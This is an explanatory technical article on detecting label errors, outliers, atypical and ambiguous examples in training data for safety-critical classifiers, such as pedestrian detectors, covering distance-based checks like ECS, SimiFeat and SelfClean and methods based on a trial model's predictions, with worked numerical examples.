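# Finding mislabelled, outlying and ambiguous training examples for safety-critical classifiers, and what the checks miss

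## What makes a training example mislabelled, outlying or ambiguous?

In supervised classification, a machine learning model learns from examples that people have already sorted into a fixed set of classes, then sorts new inputs into the same classes. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the name of its class. The labels usually come from annotators, who choose a class for each input according to written guidelines. During training, the model adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions match the labels, so it can also learn mistakes in the labels. Where a misclassification could injure someone, developers have good reason to search the data for faulty examples before training.

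Take a classifier for a car's camera. It receives small image crops and assigns each one to "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "no person". Its guidelines count wheelchair users as pedestrians. Four crops from its training set deserve a second look:

- A woman crosses the road in daylight, in full view, and the label reads "no person". This is a label error: the label is wrong under the task's own definition of the classes.
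- A scanned parking receipt has slipped in through a file mix-up, with the label "no person". The label is true, but the image has nothing to do with driving. It is an outlier.
- A man in a wheelchair waits at a crossing, with the label "pedestrian". The label is right and the car will meet people like him, but the dataset holds only a handful of such images. He is an atypical example.
- A teenager straddles a bicycle and walks it forward. The label reads "cyclist", and an annotator who knew the guidelines well could have defended "pedestrian". The crop is ambiguous.

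The bicycle example comes from Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's (2019) survey of safety evidence for learned systems, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. They used it to show that some inputs have no clearly defined true value, and they listed the resulting labelling discrepancies as an open challenge.

### Three formal definitions and a gap

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) defines the first three kinds precisely in terms of P(x), which describes how often each input x occurs, and P(y | x), the probability of each label y given x.

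Mislabelling turns an example (x, y) into (x, y*), where y* is an incorrect label. This changes P(y | x) but not P(x), because the inputs stay the same. For example, a clear image of a woman crossing the road is almost always labelled "pedestrian" among ordinary examples, but never among mislabelled ones.

An outlier, (x*, y), has a changed input that falls outside the support of P(x), the set of inputs the original data source can produce. Seedat and colleagues separate near outliers, such as an image with added noise, from far ones, such as a photograph of a cat among handwritten digits. An atypical example lies inside the support, in a region where P(x) is very small but above zero.

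The line between an outlier and an atypical example is sharp in theory, but nobody can observe the support that defines it. In a finite sample, a lone wheelchair user and a lone parking receipt are both isolated points, and a developer can separate them only by knowing where the system will operate. Ashmore and colleagues treated a fly on a camera lens as part of the environment that the model should handle, and a crack in the lens as a failure elsewhere in the system. Near outliers are especially hard to place. Seedat and colleagues created some of theirs by adding random noise to images, yet *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) lists sensor noise among the normal conditions that a driverless regional train must cope with, so the same grainy picture could be an outlier in one project and a valid rare case in another.

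These three categories leave ambiguity out. The definition of mislabelling assumes that a single true label has been replaced, and the teenager with the bicycle has no such label. An example is ambiguous when competent annotators reasonably give it different labels, so that P(y | x) is spread over several classes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng et al., 2024) makes the corresponding distinction for text between human label variation, where annotators differ for valid reasons, and annotation error, where a label is given for an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction. Disagreement alone therefore does not prove that an example is ambiguous, because one of the annotators may have made a mistake.

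A soft label can record ambiguity by giving a probability for each class instead of a single answer. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, collected answers from at least 11 annotators for each object in four image datasets, and let annotators choose "can't solve" when they could not recognise the object. If six of 11 people called the teenager a pedestrian and five a cyclist, the soft label would be about 0.55 pedestrian and 0.45 cyclist.

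Some ambiguity comes from the image, such as a blurred figure far down the road, and more careful guidelines will not remove it. Ambiguity can also come from the class definition. In the train project, Schnitzer and colleagues pointed out that one annotator might mark only the metal rails as "track" while another marks the whole structure. Narrower questions can help with this second kind. In earlier work on pedestrians, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) split "What is a pedestrian?" into whether the object was a real human and what that human was doing. Once the guidelines state that anyone walking a bicycle is a pedestrian, the teenager's crop is no longer ambiguous, and its "cyclist" label is an error.

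Each kind of example calls for a different response. The crossing woman needs a new label. The receipt should probably go, and someone should find out how it got in. The wheelchair user should stay, and Seedat and colleagues note that a developer might need to gather more examples of this kind. The teenager needs either a clearer guideline or a soft label, since a single confident label would hide a real disagreement. A developer who deletes every isolated image loses the wheelchair users along with the receipts, even though the wheelchair users are among the rare examples the model most needs. The kinds also overlap, since a wheelchair user labelled "cyclist" is both atypical and mislabelled. A person still has to inspect the examples because, as Seedat and colleagues warn, the methods that search for hard examples cannot identify which kind of hardness a dataset contains.

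### How labels go wrong

Label errors follow different patterns, which researchers call types of label noise. Let Y be the true class, Y* the recorded class and k the number of classes.

Uniform noise replaces labels at random, regardless of the input. In the notation of Seedat and colleagues, with k classes, a corrupted label of class i becomes class j with probability 1/(k − 1) for every wrong class j. A separate error rate determines how many labels are corrupted. If 5% of pedestrians in the three-class example are mislabelled, 2.5% become "cyclist" and 2.5% become "no person".

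Under class-dependent noise, the probability p_ij that an example of class i is labelled j depends on the two classes. Annotators might mislabel pedestrians as cyclists more often than as "no person". Under instance-dependent noise, which resembles human mistakes on hard cases, the probability also depends on the input x and is written p_ij(x). Annotators are more likely to mislabel a person in dark clothes at dusk than the same person at noon.

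A systematic error is the same wrong label given consistently to a whole kind of input. Suppose the annotators misunderstood the guidelines and labelled every wheelchair user "cyclist". In the formula, p_ij(x) is then close to 1 for wheelchair users, however low the error rate is elsewhere. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) traces such errors to vague guidelines and to human or automation bias. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018), however, uses "systematic" for a simpler case, in which all the wrong labels within one class point to the same other class but can fall on any kind of image.

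### Memorisation, and why consistency matters

A network can fit wrong labels because training measures only how well its predictions match the recorded labels. For each example, the training procedure computes a loss, commonly −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the recorded label, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. In the usual account, the network fits the correct majority first and the wrong labels later. Early in training, thousands of correctly labelled pedestrian images produce similar adjustments, which add up, while the adjustments from scattered wrong labels largely cancel. Once the network fits the correct majority, most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong labels. A large network has enough parameters to reduce that loss too, by memorising the wrong labels, that is, tying each one to incidental details of its image, such as one particular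 shadow.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked how small networks memorise wrong labels. They trained the networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after giving 20% of the images a random wrong label. After five passes through the data, the networks still predicted the true digit for 96.3% of the mislabelled images. Memorisation began around the eleventh pass. By the 200th pass, the networks reproduced about 98% of the wrong labels, and their accuracy on correctly labelled test images had fallen from a peak of 97.3% to 85.5%.

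Many checks depend on networks learning correct patterns before they fit wrong labels, but this order does not always hold. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks that processed the whole dataset before each update, rather than a small batch, fitted wrong labels earlier than correct ones on both arithmetic problems and MNIST.

Random label errors can do little harm if the network does not memorise them. *Who Said What* (2017) reports a network that misclassified only 8.23% of MNIST test images after each training label had been changed to a wrong one with probability 0.8. The correct label was still the most common within each class, with a share of about 20%, compared with about 8.9% for each of the nine wrong labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found similar tolerance for less evenly spread errors, as long as the correct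 label stayed the most likely by a small margin. However, accuracy depends heavily on when training stops. At the same 80% noise rate, Baygorrea and Gomes's networks reached 86.3% accuracy at their best point but only 20.0% after 200 passes through the training data.

If the wheelchair users labelled "cyclist" make up 0.2% of the dataset, these mistakes add only 0.2 percentage points to its label error rate. But none of the group has the correct label, so the network has no correct majority to learn from. It can fit all of these examples with the simple rule "wheelchair means cyclist", without memorising individual images, and the deployed classifier will apply that rule to wheelchair users it has never seen.

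Experiments mostly support this, though less starkly. Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, trained networks to outline heart structures in ultrasound images and compared random annotation errors with errors made the same way every time. The consistent errors reduced the quality of the outlines more, but the network still coped well with moderate levels of them in up to half of the training images. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found that noise that depends on the input is more harmful than noise that depends only on the class. However, the 2017 robustness experiments found that errors biased towards easily confused classes did slightly less harm than errors biased towards arbitrary ones, so a pattern in the errors does not by itself make them worse. Schnitzer and colleagues set out to control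 random labelling errors and eliminate systematic ones in their train project, but described the exact effect of wrong labels on a network as an open problem, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

### Counting what a check misses

A check typically gives every example a detection score, which is higher when the example looks more suspicious. The developer can set a threshold and flag every example whose score reaches it, or set a review budget, the share of the dataset that people can recheck, and flag the highest-scoring examples up to that share.

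Two numbers then describe how well the check worked. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are errors. The false negative rate is the share of all real errors that the check failed to flag. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, link the second number directly to the errors left behind:

remaining error rate = original error rate × false negative rate

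Suppose the pedestrian dataset has 100,000 examples, of which 5,000 are mislabelled. An error rate of 5% is plausible; Seedat and colleagues put the rate in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, above 5%. The developer can review 5,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, and the check has a false negative rate of 25%. Reviewers therefore see 3,750 real errors and 1,250 correct labels, so the precision is 75%. The other 1,250 errors stay in the dataset and make up 1.25% of it (5% × 0.25).

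For comparison, 5,000 examples picked at random would include about 250 of the 5,000 errors and miss the other 4,750 or so, while a perfect check would miss none. If only 2,000 examples could be reviewed, even a perfect check would miss 3,000 errors, a false negative rate of 60%.

The formula assumes that reviewers correct every error they see and introduce no new ones. If 4% of the 5,000 examples they reviewed had the wrong label after review, the dataset would contain another 200 errors, 1,450 in all. A developer with a real dataset also has to estimate both the original number of errors and the false negative rate. The 1,250 missed errors are the ones with the lowest detection scores, not a random quarter of the original 5,000 errors. If the trial model used to compute the scores has learned to classify wheelchair users as cyclists, the missed errors may well include the mislabelled wheelchair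 users.

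## How can distances between examples reveal suspicious data?

A classifier can learn a task only if inputs that look alike usually belong to the same class. Distance-based checks use the same assumption to inspect the training data. If a crop labelled "no person" closely resembles hundreds labelled "pedestrian", someone should check its label. Someone should also check the image itself when a crop resembles nothing else in the dataset.

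The checks use a distance between inputs and a distance between labels. For images, the simplest input distance is the pixel-wise Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. In classification, the label distance is usually 0 for the same class and 1 for different classes. Computing these distances doesn't require training a classifier on the suspect labels, so memorisation cannot hide wrong labels.

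### Equivalent classes sets

*ECS* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, 2023) describes an interactive check called equivalent classes sets (ECS). The work is aimed at safety-critical systems, particularly railways. One author works at Siemens Mobility, a train manufacturer, and the paper cites a project on driverless regional trains.

ECS measures two distances between every pair of examples, one between their inputs and one between their labels. A threshold δ_in separates small input distances from large ones, and a second threshold, δ_out, does the same for labels. In classification δ_out is 0, so any two different classes count as far apart. Each pair then belongs to one of four sets, EE, EU, UE or UU. The first letter describes the input distance and the second the label distance, with E for small and U for large.

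| Set | Inputs | Labels | Example from the pedestrian dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| EE | close | same | Two similar women crossing, both "pedestrian" |
| EU | close | different | Two similar women crossing, one "pedestrian", one "no person" |
| UE | far apart | same | The parking receipt and an empty road, both "no person" |
| UU | far apart | different | The parking receipt and a pedestrian |

A single pair proves little, so ECS counts pairs around each example. It sorts all the other examples from nearest to farthest and draws four curves, one per set. Each successive neighbour raises exactly one curve by one. For an ordinary pedestrian crop, the EE curve climbs steeply because the nearest neighbours are also pedestrians. For the crossing woman with the label "no person", the EU curve climbs instead. For the parking receipt, even the nearest neighbours lie beyond δ_in, so the UE and UU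 curves start rising almost at once. The software overlays the curves of all examples, darker where many coincide, and the user looks for curves that differ from the rest.

Sieberichs and colleagues call an example with an unexpected label an "outlier", like the crossing woman, and an example with a distant input "isolated", like the parking receipt. They point out that an outlier may be a rare but correct example.

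The demonstration of ECS used the 60,000 training images of MNIST and pixel-wise distance. An image counted as an outlier if more than 180 of its 200 nearest neighbours were close to it but had a different label. With ten classes of similar size, about 180 of 200 randomly chosen images would have a different label, so the criterion selects images whose neighbours share their label less often than chance.

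ECS flagged 804 images. Sieberichs and colleagues showed a random sample of nine, said that all of them looked strange and that most could pass for another digit, and suggested that removing such images could improve the dataset. They did not measure a false negative rate or report how many of the 804 labels were wrong. The share may be small. A later paper, *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that 0.15% of MNIST labels are wrong. At that rate the 60,000 images would contain about 90 errors, so almost 90% of the flagged images would have correct labels even if ECS had caught every error. Many were probably badly written digits, which a digit classifier must be able to read.

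The search for isolated images found about 130 with fewer than 200 close neighbours. Most had unusually many dark pixels. One "4" was far from every other image, but its nearest neighbours were mostly fours, so it is atypical rather than mislabelled.

### What QI² adds

ECS treats a pair as either close or far, with nothing in between. A companion method by the same group, the integrated quality indicator or QI², drops the thresholds. Geerkens, Sieberichs and colleagues (2023), in *QI2*, define it for a set of examples P as

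QI²(P) = (1 / |P²|) × Σ (d_in − d_out)²

The sum runs over all pairs of examples in P, and |P²| is the number of pairs. For each pair, d_in is the input distance divided by the average input distance in P, and d_out is the label distance divided by the average label distance. If label distance grows in proportion to input distance, d_in and d_out match and QI² stays near 0.

For classification, dividing by the average label distance has the useful side effect that QI² peaks sharply at a lone odd label but not at a border between two classes. In a set of 100 crops that are all about equally far apart, with 99 labelled "pedestrian" and one "no person", only about 2% of the pairs have different labels. The average label distance is therefore about 0.02, and dividing by it raises d_out for those pairs to about 50. QI² is also near 50. It falls to about 25 with two "no person" crops, and to about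 1 with an even split between the classes.

Geerkens and colleagues calculate QI² around each example for a growing number of nearest neighbours. They treat a low value with one neighbour, followed by a steep rise between 5 and 25 neighbours, as a sign of a wrong label. The value starts low because the nearest neighbour has a different label. An image on a class border also has neighbours with other labels, but its value stays low. The method also works for numerical outputs that have no classes, such as the distance to an obstacle. The paper again gives example images from MNIST as evidence and reports no false negative rate, though it proposes that people validate every potential outlier the method finds.

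The paper shows that two-dimensional maps of a dataset can make a class look more separate from the others than it is. One common mapping technique showed the nines in MNIST as one neat cluster, but in the original pixel distances, only two nines had 300 nearest neighbours that were all nines.

### Why pixel distance misleads

Euclidean distance between pixel values can place a digit closer to a blank image than to a shifted copy of itself. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, with ink at 1 and paper at 0. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, so the shifted copy is √40, or about 6.3, away from the original. A blank image differs from the original in only 20 pixels, so it is √20, or about 4.5, away.

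Sieberichs and colleagues acknowledge that pixel-wise distance usually performs badly on images, but defend using it on MNIST because the digits are centred. Pedestrians in camera images are not centred, and a change of background, lighting or pose can alter far more pixels than replacing a person with a lamp post.

Distances also become less informative as the number of pixels grows. If every pixel took a random brightness between 0 and 1, distances between ten-pixel images would typically vary by about 19% around their average. For images with 784 pixels, like those in MNIST, the variation would be about 2%. The nearest neighbour would then be hardly nearer than the thousandth, and trivial details would decide the order. The effect is milder in real images, which have more structure than random ones, but it still mattered for ECS. Sieberichs and colleagues set δ_in to 0.3 times the largest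 distance on artificial data with two input dimensions, but raised it to 0.75 on MNIST because the distances were closer together and the lower setting no longer worked well.

### Letting the nearest neighbours vote

Most recent methods measure distances between learned features. A neural network, usually trained on other data, turns each image into a vector of several hundred numbers, and images with similar content get similar vectors. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes.

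*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) introduces SimiFeat, a pair of checks that use such features. Both find the ten nearest neighbours of each example. The voting version flags an example if the most common label among its neighbours differs from its own. If eight of the crossing woman's ten neighbours are labelled as pedestrians, it flags her example because the label is "no person".

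The ranking version also uses the margin. It computes each class's share of the neighbours' labels, then divides the share for the example's own label by the square root of the sum of the squared shares. Suppose a crop labelled "cyclist" has four cyclists and six pedestrians around it. Its score is 0.4 / √(0.4² + 0.6²), or about 0.55. A crop labelled "pedestrian" with four pedestrians, three cyclists and three "no person" neighbours scores about 0.69. Four neighbours support each label, but the cyclist crop scores lower, and so is more suspicious, because its other six neighbours all share a different label. SimiFeat then uses how often neighbouring labels agree to estimate what share of each class is mislabelled, and flags that share from the bottom of the ranking.

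Using more neighbours averages out random label errors, but the extra neighbours are farther away, where the true class may be different. In one calculation by Zhu and colleagues, labels are wrong up to 40% of the time and 80% of examples share their true class with all five nearest neighbours. Going from 5 to 20 neighbours then improves the guaranteed accuracy of the vote only if at least 53% of examples share their true class with all 20. Voting also relies on errors being scattered. If all wheelchair users were labelled "cyclist", those near one another would support the wrong label.

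Features matter far more than these settings. The table below gives results for the ranking version on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where about 16% of the labels are real annotator mistakes. The middle column shows how often an example and its nearest neighbours all belonged to the same true class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of errors found, and 100% is perfect.

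| Source of the features | Neighbours all of the same true class | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Another photo collection (CIFAR-100), no labels | 18.6% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet photos with labels | 48.1% | 79.5% |
| Images and captions from the web (CLIP) | 64.1% | 87.5% |
| The CIFAR-10 photos, no labels | 69.3% | 83.3% |
| The CIFAR-10 photos with correct labels | 99.4% | 98.4% |

The best features came from a network trained on correct labels for the dataset being inspected, and a developer with a faulty dataset does not have those labels. With features learned from the CIFAR-10 photos alone, SimiFeat still did better on these human errors than the three methods in the comparison that trained a classifier on the noisy labels. Those three methods had F1 scores of 55% to 65%.

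All of these datasets contained many errors. In 2026, Sieberichs and colleagues also tested what happens when errors are rare. They ran SimiFeat's ranking version on Pascal VOC2012, a set of everyday photographs with a labelled box around each object, and treated each box as a separate image. With 40% of the labels replaced at random, F1 reached about 95%. On the cleaned dataset, before they added any errors, SimiFeat flagged between 1,794 and 4,671 of about 43,000 boxes, depending on which of the five feature sets it used. They inspected every flagged box and found 24 wrong class labels in all. Features from a network called DINOv2 produced the fewest flags, and 18 of those 1,794 boxes had wrong labels, a precision of 1%.

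SimiFeat overestimates the number of errors when there are few, which accounts for much of the excess. The false alarms also follow a pattern, with 1,125 of DINOv2's flagged boxes containing correctly labelled objects that were partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture. This matters for safety because a half-hidden pedestrian is easy to mistake for bad data, but a car's camera must recognise one.

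The group then tested KITTI, a driving dataset with 51,853 boxes and an unknown number of errors. The five feature sets together found 1,195 wrong class labels, but the best single one, from CLIP, found only 655. CLIP therefore missed at least 45% of the errors, and probably more, since nobody inspected the boxes that none of the five had flagged. However, 589 of CLIP's 655 finds carried the label "Don't Care", which KITTI uses for unlabelled or ambiguous regions, so many of these "errors" may be matters of interpretation. Among ordinary classes such as "car" and "pedestrian", CLIP found 66 of the 100 known errors. Running several feature sets seems worthwhile if the review budget allows it, because each finds errors that the others miss, but doing so also produces more false alarms.

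### Isolated inputs and faulty images

Neighbour voting cannot identify the parking receipt as out of place. The receipt's nearest neighbours may well be empty roads, which share its label "no person". Finding such an input requires ignoring labels and measuring how densely other examples surround it.

A fixed distance limit works poorly here because some regions are naturally sparse. Night scenes, for example, may be rarer and more varied than daytime ones. The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, allows for this by comparing each example with its own neighbourhood. Geerkens and colleagues summarise it as a comparison of local densities. In simplified form:

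local outlier factor = average density around the k nearest neighbours / density around the example

Density here is the inverse of the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, though the full definition also limits the influence of very small distances. If a night-time crop lies 4 units from its neighbours, and they lie 4 units from theirs, its factor is 1, which is unremarkable. If the receipt lies 4 units from a group of daytime crops that are only 1 unit apart, its factor is about 4, and the lone wheelchair user could get the same score.

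Some faulty images need no neighbours at all. DataEval's *Data Integrity*, part of the documentation of a software toolkit for testing image datasets, describes checks on simple image statistics. Unusual brightness or contrast can reveal exposure failures, low sharpness a focus problem, very low entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) a nearly empty frame, and an odd width or height a resizing mistake. The toolkit compares each value with the rest of the dataset. One of its tests is the modified z-score:

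0.6745 × |value − median| / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of the distances from the median. By default, the toolkit flags scores above 3.5. If the median brightness is 120 and the MAD is 10, a frame with brightness 60 scores about 4.0, so the toolkit flags it. The frame could come from a failing sensor or from a street at night, and according to the documentation, the test cannot distinguish the two.

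These statistics take little compute, and they catch faults that learned features may overlook. But they can miss a photograph of a cat in a pedestrian dataset, because its brightness and size can be normal. They also mislead when a fault affects most of the images. In a mostly blurred dataset, the toolkit will flag the sharp frames. DataEval also warns that if blur always accompanies one kind of scene, a model can learn blur as a feature and fail when the deployed camera is different.

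### SelfClean's three rankings

SelfClean, presented in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2024), uses a single set of features to search for off-topic images, near duplicates and label errors. The features come from a network trained on the dataset itself but without its labels, so wrong labels cannot distort them, and they reflect what varies within this particular dataset. The training is self-supervised, which means the images themselves provide the training signal. In the paper's preferred method, DINO, one network learns to match another network's output for a different view of the same image, such as a different crop.

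For off-topic images, SelfClean starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. Images that join a larger cluster late go to the top of the list. For near duplicates, it sorts all pairs of images by distance, closest first. For label errors, it compares the distance m₌ to the nearest image with the same label and the distance m≠ to the nearest image with another label:

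score = m≠² / (m₌² + m≠²)

Low scores are suspicious. If the crossing woman's nearest "no person" image is 0.4 away and the nearest image with a different label is 0.1 away, her image scores 0.01 / 0.17, or about 0.06. With the distances reversed, it would score 0.94. DataEval offers a similar ratio that averages over up to 50 neighbours inside and outside the class, which makes it less sensitive to any single mislabelled neighbour.

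Gröger and colleagues tested the rankings by planting faults in clean datasets and calculating the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fault ranks above a randomly chosen good example. Guessing gives 50%. They found that features that work well for one kind of fault can do worse than guessing for another. When they added X-ray images to STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, the off-topic ranking reached 98.4% with features from the dataset itself. With general features from ImageNet it reached only 11.4%, because the X-rays usually ranked as less suspicious than the photographs. For random label errors in the same dataset, the ImageNet features did better, reaching 97.7% compared with 90.7% for the dataset's own, presumably because ImageNet's classes resemble those of STL-10.

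Real errors were much harder to find. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) asked 933 medical crowd workers to look for faults in a dataset of more than 16,000 skin photographs with 114 diagnoses. The workers judged 32% of the labels to be clearly wrong. SelfClean reached an AUROC of 92% for near duplicates but only 58% for label errors, which was still the highest label-error score of any method tested. No method had a precision above 35% in its first 100 label-error candidates, so a reviewer would have done about as well picking photographs at random. Off-topic images made up only 4% of the dataset, but 52 of SelfClean's first 100 candidates for them were correct.

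The weak result on labels may be partly due to unreliable reference answers. Three dermatologists who rechecked a sample agreed only moderately on which labels were wrong, and their majority verdict matched the crowd's in 67% of cases. Even so, two skin diseases can look almost identical except for one feature, and nothing in self-supervised training singles out that feature. Gröger and colleagues caution in the SelfClean paper that the method may flag rare diseases.

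### Comparing images with the names of their classes

Newer methods use features that carry some information about what the labels mean. CLIP, the network used for some of the results above, learned from pairs of images and captions to place both in one space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". A check can then measure the distance between an image and its label. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for industrial images, using the cosine similarity between each image and each of its labels.

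Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, combine this distance with neighbours of both kinds:

s = d(image, label) + β × s_n + γ × s_m

For the crossing woman, the first term measures how badly the words "no person" fit her picture. s_n takes the images most similar to hers and averages how far their labels are from "no person". s_m takes the labels most similar to "no person" and averages how far their images are from hers. Both terms give more weight to close neighbours and less to neighbours whose own image and label match badly, which limits the effect of other errors nearby. Users can fix the weights β and γ in advance or tune them on a few hundred examples with known errors.

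On CIFAR-10 with human label errors, LEMoN had an AUROC of 98.1%, against 92.2% for the image-to-label distance alone. On a dataset of cars, where the label gives the exact model and year, its AUROC was only 73.1%. Web captions rarely mention the details that distinguish one model year from the next, and safety-critical classes can differ by details just as small.

Zhang and colleagues used chest X-rays to test how the choice of features affects LEMoN. They gave 40% of the X-rays the report of another patient with the same disease label, then applied LEMoN with three different networks. A network trained on a broad range of biomedical images and text gave an AUROC of 70.4%. One trained from scratch on the corrupted X-ray data gave 77.2%, and one trained on clean chest X-rays and reports gave 88.5%. The best result again required clean data, which a developer searching for errors lacks. Without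 it, a developer with a large specialised dataset may do better to train features on that dataset, errors included, than to use general ones.

Work from 2026 increasingly combines distances with a trained model. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) also uses CLIP to compare images with class names, but it looks for errors in the training dynamics, the record of a model's predictions during training. One such error is a melanoma labelled as a harmless mole. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) starts with a nearest-neighbour check, then trains a classifier on the examples that are probably clean and uses it to re-examine the suspicious ones. It adds the examples that pass to the clean set and retrains the classifier on the larger set.

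## How can a trial model's predictions expose wrong labels?

A developer can train a classifier on the suspect dataset and compare its predictions with the labels, rather than comparing examples with one another. If a trial model gives the crossing woman a 95% probability of being a pedestrian, her label "no person" needs checking. Training teaches the model which details separate the classes, and general-purpose features often miss those details. However, the model also learns from the wrong labels, and once it has memorised the woman's label, its prediction will agree with the mistake.

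The developer can avoid this by taking each prediction from a model that did not train on the example, or by recording predictions early in training, before the model starts memorising.

### Cross-validated filtering

Holding examples out is the older approach. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (2011, first published in 1999) adapted it from regression analysis, where a statistician refits a curve without a suspicious point and checks how far the point lies from the new curve. They needed it to map land cover from satellite data. Their labels came from three existing world maps, which agreed on only about 20% of the land surface.

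The filter splits the dataset into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and predicts the classes in the remaining part. It repeats this until every example has an out-of-sample prediction. An example looks suspicious if the predicted class differs from its label. Brodley and Friedl used four parts and three kinds of classifier (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear one), so each dataset needed 12 training runs.

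With three classifiers, a majority filter flags a label when at least two disagree with it, and a consensus filter flags it only when all three do. Suppose each classifier wrongly disagrees with 20% of the correct labels and wrongly agrees with 20% of the wrong labels, and the classifiers make these mistakes independently. A consensus filter then flags only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the correct labels, but misses 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, of the wrong ones. For a majority filter, both figures are 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. Real classifiers learn from the same data and tend to fail on the same examples. If they all fail on exactly the same ones, both filters make the same mistakes as a single classifier.

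Brodley and Friedl recommended consensus filters for small datasets and majority filters for large ones. They were worried about losing exceptions, such as the wheelchair user, that most classifiers would flag as mislabelled. A consensus filter keeps an exception if at least one classifier has learned it. But their filter deleted whatever it flagged. If people review the flags instead, a false alarm only takes up reviewing time, and the errors that a consensus filter misses are the bigger worry.

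They also warned that cross-validation offers little protection against systematic errors. If the same process labelled the whole dataset, the held-out part contains the same mistakes as the rest, and high accuracy on it may only show that the classifier has learned those mistakes.

### Three choices behind a detection score

Many later methods differ from this filter in just a few respects. Pickler and colleagues sort them by whether the model trained on the example, how they measure the model's disagreement with the label, and how they combine the measurements from different epochs (passes through the training data).

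In-sample predictions come from a model that trained on the example. They need only one training run, during which the developer saves the model's outputs for every example. They rely on the model predicting the true class for a while before it memorises the wrong one. Out-of-sample predictions come from a model that did not train on the example, so they need a separate run for each part of the dataset. Pickler and colleagues found that the extra runs did not consistently help, and that most methods other than confident learning worked better in-sample. One likely reason is that each cross-validation model has fewer examples to learn from.

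To measure disagreement, most methods start from the network's raw outputs. The network computes a number z_k for each class k, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Let y be the recorded label. Two common measures are then

cross-entropy = −log p_y

logit margin = (largest z_k among the other classes) − z_y

Cross-entropy and the logit margin are both higher when the label looks more suspicious. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the recorded label, whereas the margin also depends on the highest probability among the other classes. Suppose two crops labelled "cyclist" both get a probability of 0.2 for that class. The model gives the first crop 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "no person", and the second 0.4 for each. Cross-entropy is 1.61 for both crops. The logit margin is the logarithm of the highest other probability divided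 by the label's probability, so it is log(0.7/0.2), or 1.25, for the first crop and log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, for the second. This makes the margin well suited to finding errors in which annotators confuse one class with another.

The simplest way to combine epochs is to use only the last one. A second option is to average the measure over all epochs. A third is to average the probabilities first:

mean probability of class k = (1/E) × Σ p_k(t)

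Here E is the number of epochs and p_k(t) is the probability of class k at epoch t. The developer then applies the measure to the averaged probabilities, using their logarithms in place of the logits.

The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters because a single bad epoch can dominate an average of logarithms. Suppose one example's recorded label gets a probability of 0.9 in one epoch and 0.001 in the next, while another example's label gets 0.1 both times. The average cross-entropy is 3.51 for the first example and 2.30 for the second, so the first looks worse. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm gives 0.80 for the first and still 2.30 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

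| Method | Did the model train on the example? | Measure | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodley and Friedl's filter | No | Predicted class differs from label | Vote of several classifiers |
| Small-loss selection | Yes | Cross-entropy | Latest epoch only |
| Area under the margin | Yes | Logit margin | Average of the margins |
| Preferred score of Pickler and colleagues | Yes | Logit margin | Margin of the averaged probabilities |

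Small-loss selection treats the examples with the lowest loss at the current point in training as correctly labelled and the rest as suspect. Co-teaching, a well-known version, trains two networks at once, and each selects low-loss examples to train the other. Small-loss selection can miss wrong labels that the model has already memorised, because their loss is low too.

Area under the margin, which Pleiss and colleagues introduced in 2020, averages the margin over training, so it includes the early evidence. If the crossing woman's margin is 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2 over five epochs, her label looks fine at the last epoch, but the average of 0.6 is still suspicious. The published formula subtracts the other way round, so low values are suspicious there. Dataset cartography, another method based on training dynamics, averages the probability that the model gives the recorded label.

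Pickler and colleagues' own combination, the margin of the averaged probabilities, was the most dependable in their comparison. They chose the length of training by checking when accuracy peaked on held-out examples with uncorrected labels, because developers rarely have clean labels. They also tested a way of choosing which epochs to average that requires people to check the labels of up to 10% of the training set. Early trials suggested that checking more would help little.

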